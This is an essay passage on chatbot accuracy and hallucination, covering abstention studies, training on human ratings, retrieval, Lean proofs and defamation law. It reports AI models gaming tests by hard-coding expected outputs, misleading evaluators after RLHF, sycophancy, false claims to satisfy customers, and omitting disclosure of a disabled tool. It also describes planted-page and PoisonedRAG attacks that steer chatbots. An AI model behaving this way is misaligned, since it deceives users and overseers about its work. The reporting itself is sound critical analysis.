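A penalty creates an incentive to abstain, but the model must still identify which of its answers are doubtful. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of teaching this to Qwen3-14B, an open model, one of which was reinforcement learning with a version of Kalai and colleagues' penalty. None of the changes they tested brought consistent gains, but each run used only 504 questions, so larger runs might do better.

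The other method left the original model unchanged and trained a second version of it, the "selector", to judge the original's answers, using 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The system showed an answer only if the selector's estimated probability that it was right exceeded the threshold. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know". The researchers compared the selector with the original model's own P(True), adjusted to be better calibrated.

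The adjusted P(True) let through answers to 20.2% of trivia questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through answers to 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the selector would let through 264 right answers and 45 wrong ones, compared with 156 right and 46 wrong for the adjusted P(True). The strict grading may have counted some correct wordings as wrong, but the improvement held up when the researchers had part of the grading checked by hand.

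The gains did not fully carry over to a second collection of questions, NQ-Open. The selector still did better than P(True), but it scored worse than a program that always abstains. Terven and colleagues had calibrated both methods on trivia questions and did not recalibrate them for NQ-Open. A score that corresponds to 85% accuracy on one kind of question may therefore correspond to a different accuracy on another, which matters for chatbots because their users ask many kinds of questions.

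Models may also fail to act on the signals they have. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the task was to recognise questions that had no definite answer or lacked essential information. Just before a model began its reply, the researchers compared its most likely opening for an answer with its most likely opening for an abstention, such as "Unsure". The difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

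Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to about 5% of the models' components. Those in earlier layers tended to make an answer more likely, and those in later layers made it less likely, but often not by enough. Multiplying the later components' output by as much as 1,000 barely reduced unwarranted answers. A small classifier that used the activity of these components worked better, making the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did and cutting needless abstentions by more than half.

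These results count against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that a model's "I don't know" doesn't come from any sense of uncertainty, because the models were more inclined to abstain when information was missing. In a similar test by Şenol and colleagues, the models found the missing answers almost every time once the researchers put them back into the documents, so the models that had abstained were responding to the gap. But noticing that a document lacks a figure is easier than noticing that a remembered birthday is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' questions don't test the harder case either, since nobody could have answered them from the information given.

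### What OpenAI's GPT-6 system cards measure

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, describes a test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. OpenAI measured how often a new model's response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason. OpenAI reports similar improvements for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

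OpenAI warns that these error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because the test uses conversations in which models are prone to hallucinate. The selection may also favour new models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same ones. A test made up of the questions the first model got wrong would make the second look far more accurate. How much this affects the comparison depends on how many of the reported errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models.

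OpenAI also used conversations of this kind in May 2026, when it reported 37.3% fewer inaccuracies for GPT-5.5 Instant, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A relative figure like this gives readers little idea of how often they will meet an error, because a fall from 40% to 25% and one from 4% to 2.5% are both reductions of about 37%.

The two measures in the system card do not show whether a model knows more or just makes fewer claims. A response that said only "I don't know" would contain no factual errors. AA-Omniscience distinguishes these cases by counting right answers as well as wrong ones. The card's measures also do not account for confidence, so a hesitant mistake counts the same as an emphatic one.

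Another test in the card comes closer to measuring whether a model discloses its limits. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a web search, but disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message left this out. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as Astra. An answer written without the search may be right, but its reader will think it is based on sources the model never looked up.

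## What further training and outside checks add

The phrase "it only predicts likely text" describes a base model fairly well. Developers of current chatbots then train the model further on people's ratings and on answers that a program can grade. They also connect it to a search engine, and mathematicians run its proofs through software that checks every step. Each addition makes the answer depend on something besides the pretraining text, though not always on whether the answer is true.

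### Training on human approval

To train a model on human approval, a developer shows raters two answers to the same request and asks which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If the training that follows reaches its optimum, it multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the results. The number $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model.

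Under this formula, training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit that none of them asked for. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 60% of the time. The gap between the scores is then 0.41. If the model originally agreed 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 58, and the model then agrees 87% of the time.

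Training on human approval can still improve accuracy, because raters often recognise a false answer and rate it lower. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI reported that models trained this way made up information in 21% of answers on tasks such as summarising a given text, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

But raters can't reward the truth where they fail to recognise it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers about a long passage, or computer programs it had written. After the training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved of more of the model's work, although it was correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

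*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, examined how such training changes a model's claims. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In one experiment, a model acted as a shopping assistant and was rewarded for satisfying customers. When it had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature about a fifth of the time before training and more than four-fifths of the time afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it made the same claim in about one case in eight before training and about two in three afterwards.

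Liang and colleagues also propose a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between what a model claims and what it "believes". They measure belief by the probabilities the model gives when asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question. The index is near 1 if the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Training raised the index sharply from about 0.38. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had stopped reporting the facts reliably but had not become confused about them. The size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial chatbots, because the models were small and were trained only to satisfy customers, while developers of commercial chatbots reward other things too.

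### Answers that follow the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced part of this tendency to people's ratings of answers. In a large collection of human preferences, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose.

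In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become flattering. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, and that participants rated the flattering responses as better.

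In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues measured how three commercial models responded when someone disputed their answers to factual questions in mathematics and medicine. The models gave way in 58% of cases. In 44% of cases they changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in 15% they changed a right answer to a wrong one. A model that agreed with every objection would also improve whenever the objection was correct, so the 44% figure does not show that the models judged the objections well. Both figures also depend on how many answers were right to begin with, so the 15% figure is not the chance that a model will abandon a right answer.

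Nozick's conditions help separate good reasons for changing an answer from bad ones. If a model answers "1904" to a user who favours 1904 and "1908" to a user who favours 1908, it would have given each user the same answer whatever the facts were. Its answer is therefore not sensitive to the truth, even when the user happens to be right. An expert user's opinion is some evidence, and a model that follows it may be accurate as a result. But the model then only repeats the expert's own opinion while appearing to offer a second one.

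### Training on checked answers

In mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the rater with an automatic check. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. Four are right and score 1, and the other twelve score 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right attempts more likely, in proportion to how far they score above the average (0.75), and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to how far they score below it (0.25). The developer repeats this over many thousands of problems.

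This kind of training rewards correct answers regardless of their style. If the right answer had been different, other attempts would have earned the reward, so the training responds to correctness in a way that pretraining does not. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a base model, adding only a reward for following a set format. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its answers grew much longer as it began to check and revise its own steps.

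Such gains don't always come from the check. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did not help Llama or OLMo models in the same way. Shao and colleagues suggest that the training brought out methods Qwen had already learned in pretraining. A rise in one model's score is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward about what is correct.

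A check also covers only what it tests. A program can pass every test by returning the expected outputs for the test cases, yet do nothing useful with other inputs. Anthropic reported that its 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote programs like this. Similarly, a correct final answer earns the full reward even if two errors in the reasoning cancel out.

A model can be good at problems with checkable answers and still get facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues showed that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else is grading of that kind. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, the reasoning model o3 answered 59% of questions correctly in 2025, up from 47% for its predecessor, o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, up from 16%. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and so more right and more wrong ones,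 but did not establish why. Later models' results on AA-Omniscience show that developers can raise accuracy much further, but most of what people ask has no answer key.

### Answers drawn from the web

Retrieval can supply facts that the model never learned or that have changed since training. Gu and colleagues' small models did much better when the prompt included the right passage, but a chatbot has to find the passage itself and may find a bad one.

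The largest study of chatbots' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That figure, often mistaken for an error rate, includes answers with missing or misleading sources, which were the most common problem, at 31%. Major inaccuracies affected 20%. ChatGPT, for instance, still named Francis as the current pope after his death. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in a smaller study the BBC had run months earlier.

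More recent tests concern the American midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the largest, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned. The researchers put common Google searches about 63 close races to seven chatbots and AI search services, and collected 151,872 answers with nearly 1.6 million citations. The answers mostly came with sources, averaging about ten citations each.

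In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The services differed widely. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. The services also failed or refused to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

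McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the findings for the American broadcaster NPR. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), gives the companies' replies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic pointed out that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its interface for developers, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar results. The public may have seen these errors less often than the researchers did, but the nonprofit's comparison makes it unlikely that the interface explains them all.

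Other tests have found quite different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. In Gardner's data, 5.1% of answers to all questions contained a clear factual error. Neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots, because the studies used different questions and longer answers have more chances to contain an error.

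For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. Among more than 3,000 guides, one from ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The chatbots' errors often came from citing inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly written by AI. Such answers are grounded in a source but still false, and a reader who follows the citation to check them may find more machine-generated text.

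*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, adds evidence on consistency. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects. But some answers presented an outdated policy as current, or a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot answered the same question inconsistently. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, though the facts have not changed, the correct answer does not meet Nozick's adherence condition.

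A fair assessment also has to compare chatbots with the sources readers would otherwise use. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots challenged the false claims more often than the search engines did.

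### How models weigh conflicting sources

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models take into account who published a figure. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a particular news site gave a different figure, and asked again. The site's figure was correct, or too high or too low by a factor of two or three. The 132 news sites ranged from obscure to popular and from unreliable to reliable.

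The site's reliability made almost no difference. When the same claim came from a more reliable and a less reliable site, the models moved further for the more reliable one in 51–52% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much effect, but this was still tiny. Newer and larger models were better at telling helpful figures from harmful ones, but no better at telling good sites from bad.

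| What the model did | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Kept a right answer | 28.3% |
| Moved from a wrong answer towards the truth | 21.3% |
| Kept a wrong answer | 20.1% |
| Moved from a wrong answer further from the truth | 22.1% |
| Gave up a right answer | 8.2% |

By these figures, models that started with the right answer gave it up in 22% of cases. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, did so much less often. It kept a right answer 92% of the time when the site's figure was wrong.

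Models have some information about which sites are reliable but make little use of it unless prompted to, so a lack of information explains only part of why they neglect source reliability. When the prompt asked models to rate a site's reliability first, their ratings correlated moderately with the experts' (0.41), and their revisions then followed their own ratings to a similar degree (0.46).

The result is less damning because Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned the figures to sites independently of reliability, so a good newspaper was as likely to be wrong by a factor of three as a bad one. Ignoring the source therefore didn't make a model less accurate, as it would on the real web, where reliable sites are right more often. The models also received a single sentence about a site instead of searching for pages themselves, although two of them behaved similarly when the prompt described the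 figure as the result of a web search.

### Planted pages

If models give little weight to who published a page, anyone can try to influence them by publishing one. In early 2026, for *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a made-up championship. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, but Claude did not repeat it.

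The trick works best where nobody else has written on the subject, as with planted training text about a small company's founder. But even when genuine pages outnumber it, a planted page can work if it ranks high enough in the search to reach the model's context. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a collection of millions, each written to match the question closely, and the model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. They used a simple search in a laboratory, whereas commercial services filter and rank pages in ways the attacker can't see.

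Evidence on political manipulation of chatbots is mixed. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in a third of their answers to its questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found such claims in only 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly where reputable sites had published little. Both results fit the idea that planted pages succeed by filling gaps in reputable coverage.

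Web access has also made chatbots less likely to decline a question. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots gave false claims in response to 35% of test prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year, the share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to zero. The share of answers containing false claims therefore rose less steeply, from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard builds its prompts around known falsehoods and words some to elicit them, so ordinary users would see far fewer false claims.

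### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps and the basic rules of mathematics. It rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive the explanation around it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem this solves a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on.

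Lean's check is sensitive to the truth in a way that an ordinary model answer often isn't. If the theorem were false, there would be no valid proof for Lean to accept. This holds whoever wrote the proof, even if a language model found it by trying thousands of likely continuations. Lean's kernel could contain a mistake, and programmers fixed one in August 2026. But de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that users can export a proof and check it with independent software, so a false theorem would have to get past more than one program.

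Lean cannot tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. It states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

This statement is false in Lean, although it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would soon come to light. An error that makes the theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If the author required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of a theorem that has no bearing on Fermat's problem.

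An expert can spot such a slip in two lines of code, but statements can be much longer. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked them all. In January 2026, a participant in the Lean prover community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) examined an announced proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. He thought the formal statement behind it, from a largely AI-generated collection, was wrong.

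A release by OpenAI shows why checking matters. In October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the release notes warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

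About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and Xena confirms that the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign in a necessary step. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, since they reflect only the errors found within a day.

A paper can also come with Lean code that does not check its main result. Of the 290 theorems in the release that came with code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper tries to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI had never said the code covered more. Xena has no reason to think the remaining proofs would fail, but notes that nobody has yet systematically compared their statements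 with the papers.

The same care applies to OpenAI's six papers of December 2026 on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Disproving the conjecture takes only one space with the same overall form as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem, that one such space exists. The further claim that there are infinitely many is supported only by the manuscripts.

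Reading statements is therefore becoming a larger part of mathematicians' work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's skill at proving theorems but warn that rushing to translate all of mathematics into formal code could do lasting damage.

### "More convincing rather than more knowing"

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that retrieval and other tools do not change the underlying model, and so make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". Readers take citations and a tidy argument as signs of a process that never happened.

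The objection has some force against web search. A chatbot can attach links to a wrong deadline as easily as to a right one, and citations can raise readers' trust even if no one opens them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Wen and colleagues' experiment fits the objection even better, although it studied training on approval and not web search. After the training, people accepted more of the model's work, but its accuracy stayed the same.

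But the objection can't be right about every addition. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how convincing it looks, and a reader who trusts the result relies on Lean's kernel as well as on the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves allow that outputs can be grounded when "external mechanisms impose additional constraints". Readers can then have good reason to believe a theorem whether or not the model "knows" it, as they can with a pocket calculator's sums.

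Any other addition is useful if it stops the model's errors or at least flags them. A search that finds the election office's current page may do this, provided the model follows that page rather than an inaccurate copy. No program can certify the sentence "You can register until 19 October" the way Lean certifies a proof, so a voter who depends on the date still has to open the official page.

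## How answers are presented as established fact

When a voter reads that registration closes on 19 October, the way the sentence is presented affects how far they trust it. Critics say that companies present machine text as objective truth. A few companies do describe their products as truthful, but most warn that answers may be wrong. The format and tone of an answer can still suggest that somebody has settled the matter.

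### What companies and governments claim

The boldest claims come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When Musk introduced Grok 3 in February 2025, he called the chatbot a "maximally truth-seeking AI". That October, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk said the goal of Grok and Grokipedia was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", though he added that they would never be perfect. Grokipedia's articles still carried the label "Fact-checked by Grok", even though Grok had also written them. Readers usually take "fact-checked" to mean that someone other than the author has compared a text with its sources.

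The help page for Grok on Musk's social network X was much more modest, warning that Grok may "confidently provide factually incorrect information". OpenAI's terms of use tell customers not to treat ChatGPT's output as a "sole source of truth or factual information", and a line on the chat page tells them to check anything important. Google and Anthropic display similar lines. The critics' premise is therefore wrong about what most companies explicitly claim.

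These warnings use the same words under every answer, whether it is "Canberra" or an invented birthday, so readers can't use them to decide which answers to check. A model that states 68% confidence every time has the same weakness.

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. One, "ideological neutrality", concerns contested questions. The other, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

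"Truthful" could mean honest or accurate. A model could be honest and still get facts wrong, and the AA-Omniscience results show that no current model is accurate in every answer. The order also required the White House budget office (OMB) to allow for technical limitations when it wrote the detailed guidance.

The OMB guidance *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets no minimum accuracy. Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, help for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for information such as accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, or the instructions a model receives for cases where reliable information is incomplete. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. In practice,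 "truth-seeking" therefore requires vendors to provide documentation and correct violations, and a vendor does not lose its contract for a false answer alone.

The legal publication Lawfare objects that vendors can evaluate their own performance and that OMB does not make clear how a model is supposed to be truthful. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter applying the guidance to the department's own purchases, cites public trust and "institutional credibility" as reasons for it. Someone who learns that a government chatbot satisfies a truth-seeking principle could easily assume that it has passed an accuracy test, which OMB does not require.

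### One answer in place of many sources

The best-known criticism of the single-answer format predates ChatGPT. In *Rethinking Search* (2021), Donald Metzler and colleagues at Google proposed replacing the search engine's index with a language model that would answer questions as an expert does. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender replied in *Situating Search* (2022) that people search for many reasons. Some want a single fact, but others are learning about a subject, comparing opinions, or working out what to ask. A list of sources supports all of this, because users can see who wrote each page and adjust the search as they learn. Shah and Bender argued that removing these steps would make it harder to verify information, learn to judge sources, and come across something useful by chance. Quattrociocchi and colleagues similarly see the danger in "making evaluation optional".

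In 2021, Google's search page answered a question about seizures with a box of advice that included holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The box took its text from a reputable university web page that listed these as things not to do, but it left out the heading that said so. Anyone who opened the page would have seen that heading. No language model had composed the answer, so the problem comes from a format that shows text without its context, and it can occur without any hallucination.

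Defenders can reply that a list of links isn't neutral either. In *In Google We Trust* (2007), Bing Pan and colleagues secretly rearranged search results and found that students still tended to click on those near the top, even when they were less relevant. A search engine's ranking thus also reflects a judgement that users cannot inspect. Metzler and colleagues had themselves complained that language models could not cite documents supporting what they wrote, but chatbots connected to the web now usually provide links. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender still objected that the field was adopting these systems without studying what people would use them for.

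Readers can open the links to recover some of what the format removed. But an answer with ten links doesn't show which sources disagreed or which ones the system rejected. Presenting one smooth paragraph is the company's design choice, since the same model could list the sources with a sentence on each or set two conflicting accounts side by side.

### One style for facts, interpretations and advice

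Leo Lo, dean of libraries at the University of Virginia, complains in the Kansas Press Association's *How to know if you can trust an artificial intelligence chatbot’s answer* (2026) that four different types of AI answer arrive in "much the same fluent, authoritative form". A factual answer, such as the year a university opened, can be checked against a source. An interpretive answer depends on which evidence the system includes and how it treats disagreement. A constructive answer, such as a eulogy, has no single correct version but may be wrong for the occasion. A strategic answer recommends an action, so it depends on the person's goals and circumstances.

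Lo's own examples only partly support this. When he asked Google how much screen time is too much for teenagers, the AI answer gave a limit of two hours but added that the quality of the time could matter more and that the limit depended on sleep, exercise and mood. When he asked whether to take a daily aspirin, the AI answer warned of the risks and offered more specific guidance if he gave his age and medical history. Lo calls both answers good, and the caution about aspirin matched official American guidance.

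The stronger part of his point is that an answer can move from summarizing a document ("Guidelines advise weighing the benefit to the heart against the risk of bleeding") to applying it to one person ("At your age, the benefit is probably too small") without any change in style. Nobody can check the second statement against the guideline alone. A doctor's letter can make the same shift, but its readers know that a doctor has examined the patient.

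### Answers without hedges

Readers can use hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not certain" to decide which sentences to check. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that training on human ratings removes hedges because raters prefer answers that sound complete and sure. In one of his examples, a commercial model he tested in 2024 answered "3:47 PM" when asked the time in Tokyo. It did not mention that it had no access to a clock until the user questioned the answer.

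DeVilling also explains why good calibration would not solve the problem. A model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right is perfectly calibrated. But if it words every answer as "The answer is X", readers see 50 equally firm statements, 15 of which are false. He suggests training models to match their wording to their confidence, with plain statements above 90%, qualified ones between 60% and 80%, and an open admission of doubt below 60%.

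*The Polite Liar* is a conceptual paper without new measurements, but Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues had already measured much of this in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). The models they tested seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted, even when they were wrong. When the models were prompted to express their confidence, an average of 47% of their confidently worded answers were incorrect. Zhou and colleagues also examined human ratings used in post-training and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, which supports DeVilling's account of where the assured tone comes from.

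OpenAI's early models made up less information after training on the ratings, so he overstates his case when he writes that the ratings contain nothing about truth. Some current models also hedge their answers. In Şenol and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged about three times as often as GPT-5.4-mini. Both had gone through post-training, so post-training doesn't inevitably produce a firm tone.

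Developers also influence the tone through the guidelines they write for raters and the standing instructions they can add to every conversation. OpenAI's published rules for its models in 2025, for example, called for expressing uncertainty whenever the uncertainty should affect what the user does. Such a rule is better than hedging everything, because if each of DeVilling's 50 answers began with "I may be wrong", the 15 false ones would be just as hard to find.

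### Summaries that go beyond the research

An answer can also sound more certain than its source when it leaves out the limits of a study. Suppose researchers report that a drug reduced headaches in 60 adults over 12 weeks. The summary "The drug reduces headaches" extends that finding to all people and any length of time, even though it invents no facts. "Doctors should prescribe the drug" goes further by turning the finding into advice.

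In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee looked for changes of this kind. They asked ten models to summarise abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals, and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it dropped a restriction on who or what the finding covered, moved a result from the past tense into the present, or replaced a description with a recommendation. Most of the models produced broader claims than the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases.

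Human summarisers also leave out details, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. This is a ratio of odds, not of frequencies, so if 20% of the human summaries had contained one, 55% of the models' would have.

Models told to avoid inaccuracies were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralise as models simply asked for a summary. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, although the Claude models did comparatively well. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its percentages may not hold for current ones.

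Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models learn to overgeneralise from scientific writing, which often does the same, and that users' preference for answers that sound widely applicable may reinforce the habit. On that account, the habit is an unintended result of training. A company can still reduce it, for instance by lowering the model's temperature or instructing it to report findings in the past tense. This matters most to medical readers, because rewriting "reduced headaches in 60 adults" as "reduces headaches" implies that the drug also works for children.

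### Whether a chatbot's sentence is a statement of fact

Courts have had to decide how a reasonable person would understand such sentences, because defamation law generally requires a false statement of fact. The first major American ruling concerned Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate. In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. Tedone (2026) recounts in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT described a nonexistent lawsuit in which the foundation's founder accused Walters of embezzlement. It also supplied the text of the invented complaint.

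Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's central finding that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" could not have taken the output for "actual facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the story was false. The think tank AEI adds that ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he had provided and had no information about the period in question. These messages were far more useful than a general warning about mistakes because they concerned the specific answer he was reading.

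Walters's lawyers had argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI because they showed that the company knew its product produced falsehoods. The *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but…" and spreads it anyway. The brief also quoted the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

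The court disagreed, reasoning that if knowing that errors occur were enough to make a company negligent, anyone who ran a language model would be liable for every mistake, however careful they were. The ABA Journal reports that the judge found neither negligence nor "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

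Goldman thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance, since Walters failed on three separate grounds. He also notes that if general disclaimers were always enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless. The court's finding was narrower. It depended on what Riehl knew, and might not have applied to a reader who had never heard of hallucinations.

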